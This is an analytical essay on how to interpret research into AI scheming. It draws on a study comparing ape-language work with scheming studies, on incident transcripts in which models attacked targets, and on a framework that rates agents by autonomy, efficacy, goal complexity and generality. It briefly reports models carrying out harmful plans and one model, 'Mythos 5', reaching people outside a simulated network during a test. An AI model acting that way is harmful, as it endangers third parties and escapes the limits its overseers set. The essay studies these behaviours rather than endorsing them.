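Many researchers in the 1970s tried to teach apes to use language, and some thought they had succeeded. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to do the same with a chimpanzee called Nim, but he found from films of the lessons that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with work on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers don't want. They find that researchers in both fields were too quick to see human traits in their subjects, relied too much on anecdotes and descriptions, and lacked a strong theory of what they were testing.

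Summerfield and colleagues also work at AISI, and their warning, published a year before the incident, applies to interpretations of it. One dramatic transcript is an anecdote, much like the keeper's report about Sultan's rods. Järviniemi and colleagues went further by replaying the situation with controlled changes, counting the results and comparing eight models. "Motivated reasoning" is still a term from human psychology, and the evidence for it is mainly what the models wrote. But the main finding doesn't depend on that term, because anyone can check it by counting how often a model attacks after reading a given summary.

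In July, Anthropic attributed three of its incidents mainly to the models' belief that they were in a simulation, because the models had written that they were. By September it had concluded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's own statements. This error made the models look more innocent, the opposite of the effect Summerfield and colleagues describe, but both errors came from accepting an agent's words as a report of its reasons.

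The lack of theory is harder to fix with more data. None of the incidents involved scheming in the full sense, because the goal came from the prompt. Someone looking only for hidden goals could conclude that there was nothing to find, unless they counted any harmful plan as a hidden goal. A more useful question is which changes in the situation would have changed what the model did.

### Rating goals and generality separately

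In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) rate AI agents on four scales from 0 to 5. *Autonomy* is how far an agent can act without human direction. *Efficacy* combines how much the agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so full control of a simulated world gets the same rating as slight control of the physical one. *Goal complexity* rises from a single goal the agent can pursue directly to many subgoals it must balance and put in order. *Generality* rises from one task, such as playing a single game, to every mental task people can do.

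| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo scores low on generality because it only plays Go, but it gets 2 for goal complexity because winning takes a long sequence of moves. A system gets 0 on that scale only if it has no goal at all, so a game player can have a goal even if it has hardly any generality. The Waymo car also scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on goal complexity but lower on generality.

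Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have no separate scale for the number of actions available to an agent. They mention it under efficacy, where a small set of actions is one reason an agent may have little impact. They also note that Go's enormous number of possible variations was one of the hardest challenges for AlphaGo. AlphaGo still gets the lowest efficacy rating in their table, because nothing it does affects anything outside the game.

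These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The scale for goal complexity rates both how complicated a goal is and how well the agent can break it down, so a weak agent with a complicated goal has no obvious place on it. The scale also doesn't provide a way to find out whether a system has a goal at all. To do that, an experimenter still has to change the outcome or block the route.

Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, the same model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings. They didn't rate Mythos 5, but its exercise fits the description of a goal with many subgoals in a particular order, and an internet connection let it act on people outside the simulated network. Without that connection, it could have done far less damage, even if it had tried just as hard to get the flag. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests.
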